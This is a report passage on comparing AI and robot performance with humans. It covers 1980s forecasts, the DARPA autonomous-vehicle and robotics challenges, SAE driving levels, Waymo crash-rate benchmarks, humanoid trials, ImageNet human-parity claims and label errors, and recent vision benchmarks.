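The most striking number was for translation. Gevarter reported that the Weidner system, with a person correcting its output, could translate up to eight times as fast as a person alone, a time ratio of 0.125. This ratio measures how much the system helped a person, but not how well it translated by itself. Gevarter did not cite a test or specify the type of text or the standard of quality.

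He also put the system's speed at about 100 words an hour. If both numbers were right, an unaided translator would manage only 12 or 13 words an hour, or about one sentence. Professional translators work many times faster than that, so the 100 is probably a misprint.

Expert systems were the most obvious programs to test properly against human experts, since they were built to do experts' work. At least one such test had already been published. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues reported a blind test in which eight specialists judged treatments proposed for ten patients with meningitis, without knowing their source. The specialists rated 65% of the proposals from MYCIN, an expert system, as acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five specialists at Stanford. Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better, but the test was much stronger evidence than a general claim that a program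 performed like an expert. Gevarter left it out of his chapter on expert systems.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Gevarter gave many forecasts, and enough time has passed to check most of them. He named the forecaster in some cases, but in others he wrote that something "is anticipated", so some of the forecasts attributed to him below may have come from the researchers he had read.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Outcome |
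|---|---|---|
| No substantial progress on general-purpose vision for a decade or more | Gevarter | Correct. Recognition of varied photographs improved sharply after 2012. |
| Computers do about 90% of visual inspection in industry by about 1993 | Gevarter | Wrong. People still inspect many products by eye. |
| No automatic dictation before the 1990s, then Japanese first | Gevarter | Right about the date, wrong about the language. Dragon Systems sold English dictation software in 1990 for speakers who paused between words, and in 1997 for continuous speech. |
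| Commercial speech understanding as good as ARPA's systems, in near real time, by about 1990 | Gevarter | Late. Telephone services that understood spoken requests for share prices or flight times spread in the late 1990s. |
| No useful system for unrestricted conversation for more than a decade | Gevarter | Correct. Chatbots that could discuss almost any subject became widely available in 2022. |
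| Assembly makes up 35–40% of US robot orders in 1990, and spot welding 3–5% | Laura Conigliaro | Wrong about welding, which remained a major use of robots. |
| Robots may begin to have a significant effect on mechanical assembly by 1990 | James Albus | Partly right, especially in Japanese electronics factories. |
| A limited household robot may be practicable before 1990 | Joseph Engelberger | Late. Robot vacuum cleaners reached a mass market after 2002. |
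| Fully automatic factories from perhaps around 2000 | James Albus | Mostly wrong. A few plants can run unattended for long periods, but people still work in nearly all factories. |
| Programs begin to build stores of knowledge from text, with some human help, around 2000 | Gevarter | About right. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published a program that did this with web pages in 2000. |
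| Semi-autonomous robots explore, mine and manufacture on other worlds from about 1995 | Gevarter | Right only about exploration. NASA's Sojourner rover reached Mars in 1997. |

The correct forecasts about vision and conversation were also the least likely to be wrong. "More than a decade" would have been right whether conversation programs arrived in 1995 or 2095. Managers could tell from it that they shouldn't expect such a program soon, but not that they would have to wait almost 40 years.

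Some of the other forecasts are hard to judge because their terms were vague. Engelberger did not specify what a limited household robot would do. A robot vacuum cleaner cleans floors and little else, so someone who had expected help with cooking or laundry would say he was wrong by much more than twelve years. Albus wrote only that robots "may begin" to affect assembly by 1990, so a handful of successful factories could make his forecast correct.

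Conigliaro and Engelberger were both too optimistic. Their commercial interests might have contributed, but they can't be the whole explanation for such optimism. Albus, who worked for the government, made the boldest forecast, that automatic factories would make components for other automatic factories and that each generation would be cheaper and more sophisticated than the last. Gevarter had no obvious stake in vision systems, yet he greatly overestimated how quickly they would replace human inspectors.

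Albus was more reliable about what would cause delays. He expected the cost of software to be the main obstacle to better robots, even as computer hardware rapidly became cheaper. He also warned that it would be many years before welding robots could work unsupervised unless spending on software increased many times over.

Even where his forecasts were correct, Gevarter did not anticipate how the technology would improve. He expected progress in vision to come from programs that reasoned with general models of objects or by analogy, and he thought conversation would require programs with detailed knowledge of the world and of a speaker's aims. The later advances came mainly from neural networks, which learned from very large collections of images and text. Programmers did not have to write most of that knowledge as rules, which was the step that had made each expert system so slow to build.

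## Public trials of autonomous vehicles and robots since 2004

Gevarter's survey for NASA relied heavily on what manufacturers and researchers wrote about their own machines. A machine's abilities are harder to exaggerate in a public contest, because the organiser sets the task and the rules, every machine attempts the same course, and spectators can see which ones fail. The result shows what those machines could do on that date, although one event is a small sample.

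DARPA, which as ARPA had paid for the speech project of the 1970s, held several such contests for vehicles and robots. These were the results of the main four:

| Contest | Course and time limit | Finalists | Completed | Best result |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2004 | 142 miles of desert, 10 hours | 15 | 0 | 7.4 miles |
| 2005 | 132 miles of desert, 10 hours | 23 | 5, one of them late | 6 hours 53 minutes |
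| 2007 | About 52 miles of streets with traffic, 6 hours | 11 | 6, three of them late | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 2015 | Eight disaster-response tasks, 1 hour | 23 | 3 | 44 minutes 28 seconds |

### Two races across the desert

Congress wanted a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, a goal the military fell far short of. Research vehicles of the time could cross difficult ground only very slowly. DARPA therefore offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. According to Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004), the rules banned remote control, but a crewed vehicle followed each robot and could stop it in an emergency.

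Of the 106 teams that applied to the 2004 Grand Challenge, 15 qualified, and two of those withdrew before the start. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists what happened to the other 13. Four got no further than the starting area, where one locked its brakes, one circled the wrong way and two ran into walls. Another flipped over at its first right-angle turn. One stopped halfway up a hill because it did not apply enough throttle, and a football-sized rock stopped another. The vehicle that went furthest, from Carnegie Mellon University, ran off the road on a mountain bend after 7.4 miles, about 5% of the course.

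DARPA called the event a success because it had attracted so many newcomers. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) gives a better reason, based on the vehicles' performance. The leading robots had covered only a few miles, but at sustained speeds that nobody had demonstrated before.

DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race nineteen months later, on a different desert route of 132 miles. Stanford University's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen, won in 6 hours 53 minutes at an average of 19.1 mph. DARPA (2006) gave the exact time as 6:53:08, while Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Five robots finish DARPA racecourse* (2005) gave 6:53:58. Two Carnegie Mellon vehicles finished in 7:05 and 7:14, and one funded by an insurance company finished in 7:30. The fifth finisher, a 16-ton truck called TerraMax, averaged 10.2 mph, which implies a time of almost 13 hours.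 DARPA had stopped it at sunset and let it complete the course the next morning.

All but one of the 23 vehicles in 2005 went further than the best vehicle of 2004, but the median vehicle covered only 26 miles, a fifth of the route. Stanley represented the state of the art, but an army planning to buy such vehicles would have learned more from the 18 that did not finish.

People did part of the navigation before the robots set off across the desert. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a computer file of GPS waypoints (2,935 of them, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*), with the width of the permitted corridor and the speed limits. The robots had to stay in the corridor and avoid obstacles, none of which moved. Carnegie Mellon's team had gone much further in its preparations for the 2004 race. Urmson (2004), a member of that team, describes a map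 of about 50,000 square miles that software and human experts used to plan a safe route.

DARPA did not publish a human driver's time for comparison, but it estimated that a vehicle travelling at the speed limits would need about six hours. Stanley took about 1.15 times as long. DARPA said the finishers showed "conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at useful speeds and distances. The best vehicles could do this on that route when given a file of waypoints. DARPA also acknowledged that driving safely in all environments remained unsolved, especially in towns and close to people.

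### City streets without pedestrians

The 2007 race took place on the streets of a disused air base in California. Eleven robots shared the roads with one another and with 30 cars driven by professionals. They had to merge, park, cope with blocked roads and take their turn at junctions. DARPA gave the teams a map of the roads two days ahead, but gave them the list of places to visit only five minutes before each robot started.

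According to MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007), the judges this time considered how well the robots drove as well as how fast they finished, so one that kept rolling through stop signs would probably have lost even if it finished first. The judges reviewed video and vehicle data overnight. They announced the order of the winners but not the final adjusted scores, so outsiders could not check how much each traffic offence had counted.

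Carnegie Mellon's Boss won. Stanford's Junior crossed the line a minute earlier, but DARPA timed each car separately and Boss was about 19 minutes faster. Virginia Tech's Odin came third. The Register (2007) reported that three more robots finished after the six-hour limit, and Urmson and colleagues add that all three had needed some human intervention. Two of them, from Cornell and MIT, had bumped into each other at low speed while trying to share a lane. Officials had removed the other five from the race, including TerraMax, which they stopped just before it would have driven into a building.

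In their 2009 account, Boss's builders openly described mistakes and recoveries that a list of finishers would not show. The car twice mistook a clear road for one blocked by traffic and made a U-turn, driving two unnecessary miles. Its error-recovery software intervened 17 times, or about once every three miles, and spent 11 minutes in total getting the car out of trouble. The software tried cautious manoeuvres first and riskier ones if those failed. The first attempt worked 14 times, generally without spectators noticing anything wrong.

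The race also had no pedestrians, traffic lights or bumper-to-bumper queues, and the professional drivers behaved well. Urmson and colleagues called it "not wholly representative of daily driving" and said engineers did not yet know how to prove that such a complicated system was safe.

### Disaster robots and their operators

For its 2015 finals, DARPA asked for robots that could enter a damaged industrial site. Each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, cross or clear rubble, climb stairs and do a surprise task. The robots carried their own power, and Scientific American notes that no safety line held them up.

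DRC-Hubo, from the South Korean university KAIST, completed all eight tasks in 44 minutes 28 seconds and won $2 million. The second team, IHMC Robotics, took 50 minutes 26 seconds, and Carnegie Mellon's took 55 minutes 15 seconds, according to The Robot Report. No other team completed all eight, and several robots fell heavily.

Human operators in this contest could see through the robots' sensors and send commands. *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, the official account, explains that the organisers deliberately degraded the communications link to encourage supervised autonomy, in which a person chooses an action, such as opening a door, and the robot works out the movements. Teams earned points for completing tasks, so their scores do not show how much of the work the operators did. Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that the contest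 involved a lot of remote operation and that robots were far from being able to do such tasks alone.

Observers disagreed about how bad the falls were. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* (2015) called most of the robots unimpressive. Robohub replied that tethers had caught falling robots in the trials of December 2013, so nobody had seen such crashes then. The scores support Robohub. Its *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* points out that only three of 16 teams earned more than half the points in 2013, while ten of 23 did so in the finals, even though the conditions were harder.

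The robots were still very slow. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* quotes the organiser, Gill Pratt, telling the audience that they could do the same tasks in five minutes. By his estimate, DRC-Hubo took about 8.9 times as long as a person would. The writer for Popular Science thought his kindergarten-age daughter would need ten minutes, which makes the ratio 4.4. Neither man had timed anyone, so both ratios are based on guesses.

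### Laboratory visits instead of races

While teams were preparing for the early races, six American experts visited laboratories in Japan, South Korea and Western Europe to assess robotics research for the World Technology Evaluation Center, an American organisation that reviews foreign research. US government agencies paid for their report, *International Assessment of Research and Development in Robotics* (2006).

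The panel judged that the United States led in outdoor navigation and in robots for space and defence, Japan and South Korea in humanoid robots, and Europe in vehicles for structured environments, including urban transport. It also worried that the United States, unlike Japan and South Korea, had no national robotics strategy.

Visits let the experts ask about many kinds of robot that no race included, and about work that was years from being ready. But hosts choose what to show their visitors. The rankings also don't measure how far a technology is from human performance, so a country can rank first in one that still does not work very well.

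DARPA's early races could not have shown which country was ahead, because in 2005 every team leader had to be a US citizen. A Korean team's win in 2015 fits the panel's view of humanoids, but one win is weak evidence, and the runner-up used an American robot.

### Levels of driving automation

As car makers began selling systems that did part of the driving, engineers needed a common way to describe them. In 2014 SAE International, an engineering association, published a scale that the industry still uses:

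| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and stays ready to act |
| 3 | Drives under certain conditions | Takes over when asked |
| 4 | Drives under certain conditions and makes itself safe if something goes wrong | Need not take over |
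| 5 | Does the same wherever a person could drive | Need not take over |

The levels describe how a system and a person divide responsibility, not how well the system drives. According to the standard, a level is assigned rather than measured, and reflects what the manufacturer designed the system to do.

A shuttle that drives slowly around a car park with nobody in charge can be Level 4. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer through cities and on motorways, but it is Level 2 because the driver must keep watching and remains responsible. Boss would have counted as roughly Level 4 on its closed air base in 2007, though most people would rather have the Tesla drive them through a busy town. A car can also move from Level 2 to Level 3 through a change in who is responsible, without any improvement in its software.

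Levels 3 and 4 apply only under the conditions for which the system was designed, such as certain roads, speeds or weather. Two Level 4 cars may therefore have very different abilities, and assessing how well either one drives requires records of what happens on the road.

### Comparing driverless taxis with human drivers

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. Its staff can answer a car's questions remotely, but they do not normally steer it. Since the cars drive millions of miles among ordinary traffic, researchers can compare their crash rate with that of human drivers:

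crash rate = number of crashes ÷ miles driven × 1,000,000

The comparison is only fair if both groups drive on similar roads. Suppose, with invented figures, that people have two injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six in the city centre. They do 75% of their driving in the suburbs, so their average is three. A driverless fleet has four crashes per million miles but does 80% of its driving in the centre. On the same mix of roads, people would have:

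(0.2 × 2) + (0.8 × 6) = 5.2 crashes per million miles

The fleet looks 33% worse than the city's average driver, but it is 23% better than people on the roads it actually uses.

Tesla has published lower crash rates for cars using its Autopilot system than for cars driven by people. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, showed that this advantage largely disappeared once he adjusted for road type and driver age, because people mostly used Autopilot on motorways, where crashes are rarer.

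Unreported crashes cause a second problem. Driverless-car companies have to report even fairly minor crashes to the US road-safety regulator, but people often don't call the police. The regulator estimates that police records miss about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. If the 5.2 crashes in the example came from police records, the corrected figure would be:

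5.2 ÷ (1 − 0.32) = 7.6 crashes per million miles

The fleet's advantage then grows from 23% to 48%. More than half of that 48% depends on a national estimate that may not apply to the city in question. Crashes that set off airbags or cause serious injuries are more likely to be reported, so their counts need less correction, but they are also much rarer.

Kusano and colleagues (2025) applied both kinds of adjustment in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They divided crashes into 11 types, counted them regardless of fault, and compared Waymo's rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. Serious-injury crashes were 85% less frequent, but there were so few that the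 true reduction could plausibly have been anywhere from 39% to 99%. Waymo later reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles to September 2025.

The researchers worked for Waymo. They published their method and much of the crash data, so outsiders can check the calculation but must rely on Waymo for how many miles its cars drove and where.

Critics have also objected to the human baseline. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, points out that average crash rates include drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features, so a careful, sober person in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo made a similar comparison in 2022, when it simulated a small set of real fatal crashes with its own system and with a model of a driver who was never impaired or distracted. Its system avoided 75% of the collisions and the model driver 62.5%, a much smaller gap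 than in the comparison with ordinary traffic.

Deaths are harder still to compare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, of the research institute RAND, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate was lower. If deaths occur independently, the answer is:

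miles needed = −ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the roads they use. As of late 2025, it was plausible but unproven that they also kill fewer people. Even with no deaths, 127 million miles would be far too few to show this, and each death raises the distance required.

Crash rates can also miss bad driving. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and the company recalled its software to fix the fault. No child was hurt, so a table of injury crashes would not have included these cases, though the judges of the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge would have penalised them.

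### Humanoid robots in races, homes and factories

In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half marathon in Beijing on a track beside thousands of human runners, and six finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes, about 2.6 times as long as the fastest man. It fell once, and its team changed its battery three times. People ran alongside the robots to guide, control or catch them, so the results depended on the human teams as well as the robots.

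A year later, a robot made by the Chinese phone company Honor won the same event in about 50 minutes, faster than the human world record of about 57. It navigated by itself. A remotely controlled robot finished about two minutes sooner, but the rules added 20% to the times of such robots. The organisers said that about 40% of the robots ran without remote control. There were still mishaps, including one robot that fell at the start and another that hit a barrier.

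The winning time fell by more than two-thirds in a year, which shows remarkable progress in legs, motors and balance but is much weaker evidence that robots can do housework. A running robot repeats the same movement on a prepared road, while a robot emptying a dishwasher has to handle wet, fragile objects that it may never have encountered.

In October 2025 the firm 1X began taking orders for NEO, a household humanoid priced at $20,000. When Joanna Stern tried it for the Wall Street Journal, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it during every task. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a nearby fridge and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Her test showed what NEO's body could do under human control, but not how often the robot would fail by itself.

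Robots with simpler bodies have done better without remote control. The firm Physical Intelligence reported in November 2025 that a pair of robot arms had made espresso for 13 hours, and that another robot had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. Learning from practice and from human corrections had roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. The firm ran these tests itself, on tasks it had trained the robots to do. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a public contest that year, teams tried 50 complete household tasks in simulation. The winning program scored 26%, even with partial credit for unfinished work.

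Factories offer humanoids a more structured environment. Figure, an American firm, said in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, an average of about 72 parts an hour. Figure's target was to place more than 99% of the parts correctly, with no human intervention during a shift. At exactly 99%, a robot working at that average rate would misplace a part about every 83 minutes, and someone would have to notice and correct it. The robots repeated one job, much like the fixed robot arms of the 1980s, so the trial is better evidence of endurance than of the range of work a humanoid can do.

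## Image recognition compared with human error rates

The factory vision systems of 1982 recognised parts by their silhouettes under controlled lighting. By 2010 researchers were working on programs that could name the object in an ordinary photograph, and some of them started an annual contest to compare these programs on part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the internet. The best-known claim of human parity in vision came from this contest in 2015. Like Microsoft's claim about telephone speech a year later, it depended on a very small margin.

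### A thousand categories and five guesses

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest's first five years. Programs learned from about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, including container ships and breeds of dog. The organisers then tested the programs on 100,000 other images whose labels they kept secret.

Each image had only one official label, because labelling every object in so many photographs would have cost too much. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program could not know which fruit to name. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image and counted the answer as correct if any guess matched the label:

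top-5 error = images with no matching guess ÷ all images

If a program guesses "apple, lemon, strawberry, fig, bowl" for that photograph, it is correct. If it misses the label on 60 images out of 1,000, its top-5 error is 6%. A program that picked five categories at random would have an error of 99.5%.

In 2012 a neural network called SuperVision won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of 16.4%, while the runner-up had 26.2%. Most entrants switched to similar networks the next year. The 2014 winner, Google's GoogLeNet, reached 6.7%.

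### Where the human figure came from

To compare GoogLeNet with people, Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. A person chose five categories for each image. Untrained people found this extremely hard, often because they did not know that the right category was on the list, so the researchers relied on two annotators who had practised.

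Andrej Karpathy, one of the researchers, practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images. His top-5 error was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The other annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and had an error of 12.0%, compared with GoogLeNet's 5.8%. Labelling took about a minute per image on average, though images of some animals took several minutes.

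Karpathy made 76 errors and GoogLeNet made 102, but for different reasons. These were the main ones:

| Cause of error | Karpathy | GoogLeNet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Did not think of the category | 18 | – |
| Several objects in the image | 12 | 24 |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |

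Karpathy mainly had trouble knowing the categories, while GoogLeNet often failed to recognise things that were obvious to him. Russakovsky and colleagues expected that people would soon need significant effort, expertise and time to beat the best programs.

### Microsoft's claim in 2015

Five months later, in February 2015, a Microsoft team in Beijing combined six networks and reported an error of 4.94% on the full test set. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) called this the first result to surpass the reported human figure of 5.1%. The team's best single network had an error of 5.71% on a separate set of images, which was higher than the human figure. Another group reported 4.82% at about the same time.

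The human figure was much too imprecise to support a claim about a gap of 0.16 percentage points. If Karpathy had labelled a different random sample of 1,500 images, he would have had a slightly different error rate. The usual formula gives the size of this uncertainty:

standard error = √(0.051 × 0.949 ÷ 1,500) ≈ 0.57 percentage points

95% range = 5.1 ± (1.96 × 0.57) ≈ 4.0% to 6.2%

The margin of error on Karpathy's result, 1.1 points either way, is about seven times the 0.16-point gap between Karpathy and the system. On 1,500 images, the system's error rate of 4.94% would mean 74 mistakes, two fewer than Karpathy made. Russakovsky and colleagues thought that about five of those 1,500 images had the wrong official label. To shrink the margin to 0.16 points, Karpathy would have had to label about 73,000 images, which would take 30 working weeks at one a minute.

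This calculation accounts only for chance in which images he saw, and not for the differences between people, which were far larger. The two annotators' error rates were almost seven points apart, so Microsoft's system was clearly better than one of them and roughly level with the other.

He and colleagues noted that the human baseline came from one dedicated labeller and warned that their result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general. Their system still made mistakes that people would easily avoid, especially where context mattered. Microsoft was less careful, announcing that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" to classify the contest's objects. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* later relied on the same study for its human figure.

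### Dog breeds, wrong labels and several right answers

One objection to the comparison is that the contest tested specialist knowledge as well as sight. Of the 1,000 categories, 118 were breeds of dog. Most people can see that a komondor is a dog, but they can't name the breed. The programs had about 1,200 training images per category, while Karpathy had 13 examples to look at, plus whatever he remembered from practice. A dog breeder might have beaten both Karpathy and the programs on those images. The comparison is still fair for someone who needs breeds identified, but it is weak evidence of how well people and machines see.

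Some official labels were also wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that this affected only 0.3% of images. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the contest's 50,000 validation images, a public set that researchers use for testing, and put the figure at about 12% (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, 2026). That includes the 3.8% of images that contain nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Volkov and colleagues checked much more thoroughly and also revised the definitions of some categories, which probably explains much of the difference. They traced one photograph of a "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The snake was a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost identical.

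The remaining objection is that many images have more than one right answer. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for nearly 40% of images, people chose some other label at least as often as the official one. Allowing five guesses helps with this but makes some distinctions too easy. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle can list all five.

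A better method is to list every valid label for each image, allow one guess, and accept any label on the list. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected five human ratings of each proposed label and gave more weight to reliable raters. For animals, it counted the official label as a sixth rating because those labels often came from an expert website. It kept 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and discarded the other 3,163 images, which had no labels left.

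### Five people tested again in 2020

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) used this kind of scoring in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* to compare 72 programs with five trained people. Three of the five first spent months reviewing each distinct answer the programs had given for about 40,000 images and marking it right or wrong. They found more than one valid label for 18.2% of the validation images.

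The five then trained on other images, with special exercises on dogs, monkeys and insects. They wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog-show judge about the hardest breeds. Each then labelled 2,000 images and could consult the guide and 100 examples per category. They took a median of 26 seconds per image, but spent up to 40 minutes on the hardest.

Half of the test images came from the original validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a new set that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) had collected by closely following the original procedure. Researchers had tuned programs on the original images for almost a decade, and the new set was meant to test how well those programs would do on images they had not been tuned on. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reported that accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images.

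These are the error rates from the 2020 comparison, with one guess per image. "Objects" means the 590 categories that are not living things, and the program is FixResNeXt, the most accurate one tested:

| | Original, all | New, all | Original, objects | New, objects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Person A | 8.1% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Person B | 5.3% | 6.1% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Person C | 3.8% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
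| Person D | 4.3% | 5.2% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Person E | 2.7% | 3.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Best program | 4.5% | 10.4% | 5.0% | 10.9% |

On the original images, the program's accuracy was in the middle of the human range. Shankar and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the program and Person E, the most accurate of the five people, but the evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.037), especially since they chose Person E after seeing the results. Using better-trained people and better scoring, they also calculated that all five people were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the programs of early 2015, when Microsoft made its claim.

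The difference is much clearer on the new images, where every person's error rate changed by less than one percentage point while the best program's more than doubled. On new images of objects, the five people had an average error rate of 2.1%, and the program's was about five times as high. All five people got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 programs got the same 27 images wrong, 19 of which showed objects, such as a cup and a nail.

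*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop on ImageNetV2 to images with several valid labels, which are more common there than in the original set. This is probably right for the drop that Recht and colleagues first measured. But Shankar and colleagues had already counted any valid label as correct, and they still found drops of 5 to 8 points for the programs.

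The study also has weaknesses. All five people tested were among its authors, and they judged which answers were correct, though without knowing which were their own. Three had seen the test images while reviewing the programs' answers. Those three waited six months before starting to train, and the two who had never seen the images did at least as well as the best program, so memory is unlikely to explain the result.

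### What ImageNet can still measure

All of these comparisons with humans are now out of date. The contest ended in 2017, when the winner's top-5 error was about 2.3%, less than half of Karpathy's. Most systems people now use for images are image-and-language models, which can answer questions about a picture as well as name what is in it.

Volkov and colleagues tested several of these models on their corrected labels, with one guess per image. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 77.6% of images, compared with 72.5% under the official labels. EVA-02, a program trained on ImageNet's own categories, scored 91.4% with the corrected labels and 91.3% with the official ones. But on images with one valid label and a wrong official one, GPT-5.4 scored 46.1% and EVA-02 35.6%. EVA-02 had probably learned some of the patterns in how ImageNet was labelled, as well as what the objects look like.

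The image-and-language models also had less trouble with some kinds of image that GoogLeNet had struggled with in 2014. On toys, drawings and other imitations of an object, GPT-5.4's accuracy was only about 2 percentage points lower than usual, while EfficientNetV2, an older type of program, was almost 10 points less accurate than usual. On objects that a viewer could identify only by reading text in the picture, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 9 points higher than usual and EfficientNetV2's was 7 points lower.

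When trained annotators working with Volkov and colleagues disagreed with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, about difficult images, they accepted the model's answer about half the time. It is therefore no longer obvious who should decide the correct labels. Volkov and colleagues concluded that people and models working together label images better than either does alone. This may be true, but people who can see a model's suggestions may copy its mistakes. The study did not measure human error rates.

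Researchers have tried to make harder tests by keeping only the images that programs get wrong. This also selects mislabelled images, because a program that correctly names the object in one is marked wrong. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 images, 100 are mislabelled, and a program correctly identifies all of those and 95% of the rest. It is marked wrong on 595 images, of which about 17% are mislabelled. If it improves to 99% on the correctly labelled images, it is marked wrong on 199, and about half of those are mislabelled.

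*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in the image recognition test ImageNet-Hard have wrong labels. A program that appears to fail on a third of that test may therefore be making few real mistakes. But the estimate relies on one volunteer's judgement for the images that did not come from ImageNet.

### Counting, spatial relations and unfamiliar scenes

Recent tests have moved away from naming objects, and people still do much better than AI systems on some of them. *CountVideoBench* (2026) tests counting objects in short videos. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) tests understanding spatial relations on a computer screen, where a model has to find an item from a description of its location. *VIEW2SPACE* (2026) tests piecing together a scene from views at a few separate positions.

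| Task | People | Model |
|---|---:|---|
| Give the exact count in a video | 90.8% | 26.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro and LLaVA-Video-7B) |
| Find the right item on a screen | 96.9% | 32.4% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Answer multiple-choice questions about several views | 89.9% | about 60% (GPT-5) |
| Mark an object's position (average overlap) | 81.6% | 16.5% (Qwen3-VL-4B) |

Companies have since released newer versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT, so some of these gaps may already be smaller.

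In the counting test, 20 people watched 104 videos. The least accurate person was right 71.2% of the time, far more often than the best models. The formula used for Karpathy's figure gives a range of about 18% to 35% for the models' 26.9%, so a small sample can't explain the gap. However, the conditions favoured the people, who could take as long as they liked, while the models processed ten frames in a single pass.

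The models also made different mistakes from people. People counted correctly at least 74% of the time whatever the true number was, and their wrong answers were spread fairly evenly around it. The models did well on some numbers and very badly on the ones next to them, which suggests that they were partly favouring certain answers instead of counting.

Models have similar trouble with still images. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025), the models struggled most when a picture contained several types of object. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, tested seven models and found that their accuracy depended heavily on the number, type and arrangement of the objects. They traced the errors to the step that turns a model's internal representation into an answer. When they retrained only the output layer, accuracy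 rose by up to 21%. In Firestone's terms, the models seem to have had more competence at counting than their performance showed. Neither study gives a human error rate.

The gap in *GUI-Primitives* is harder to interpret, because people and models did not do quite the same task. People were scored on whether they selected the right item, while models had to give a point on the screen that fell inside the item's box. A model could therefore identify the right button and still fail by pointing slightly to one side of it. Such misses may account for some of the 65-point gap, but the scores don't show how much. Model size made little difference. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, scored 24.5%, about the same as the much larger Claude Haiku 4.5.

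*VIEW2SPACE* tested five people, all undergraduates or master's students, and their multiple-choice scores ranged from 85% to 93.6%. They also drew boxes around objects to mark their positions. The researchers scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered. The human score on this task was 81.6%, but some people drew their boxes roughly, so careful people would probably have scored higher.

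Models that the researchers had trained for these tasks came within about 10 points of the human average at marking positions, so general-purpose models may lack relevant training more than ability. But that training also makes the specialised models' scores weaker evidence of how they would handle a scene unlike any they were trained on.

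## The OECD's scales of AI and robot capability

Image tests cover a small part of what people do at work. The OECD has tried to compare AI with people across the whole range of human abilities. It began with a test written for people and later wrote its own scales.

### Computer scientists judge an adult skills test

The test was the Survey of Adult Skills, known as PIAAC, which about 250,000 people took in its first cycle. Its literacy questions use everyday texts such as job adverts and emails, and its numeracy questions involve things like budgets and charts. Computer scientists read each question and judged whether AI could answer it, but no AI system took the test.

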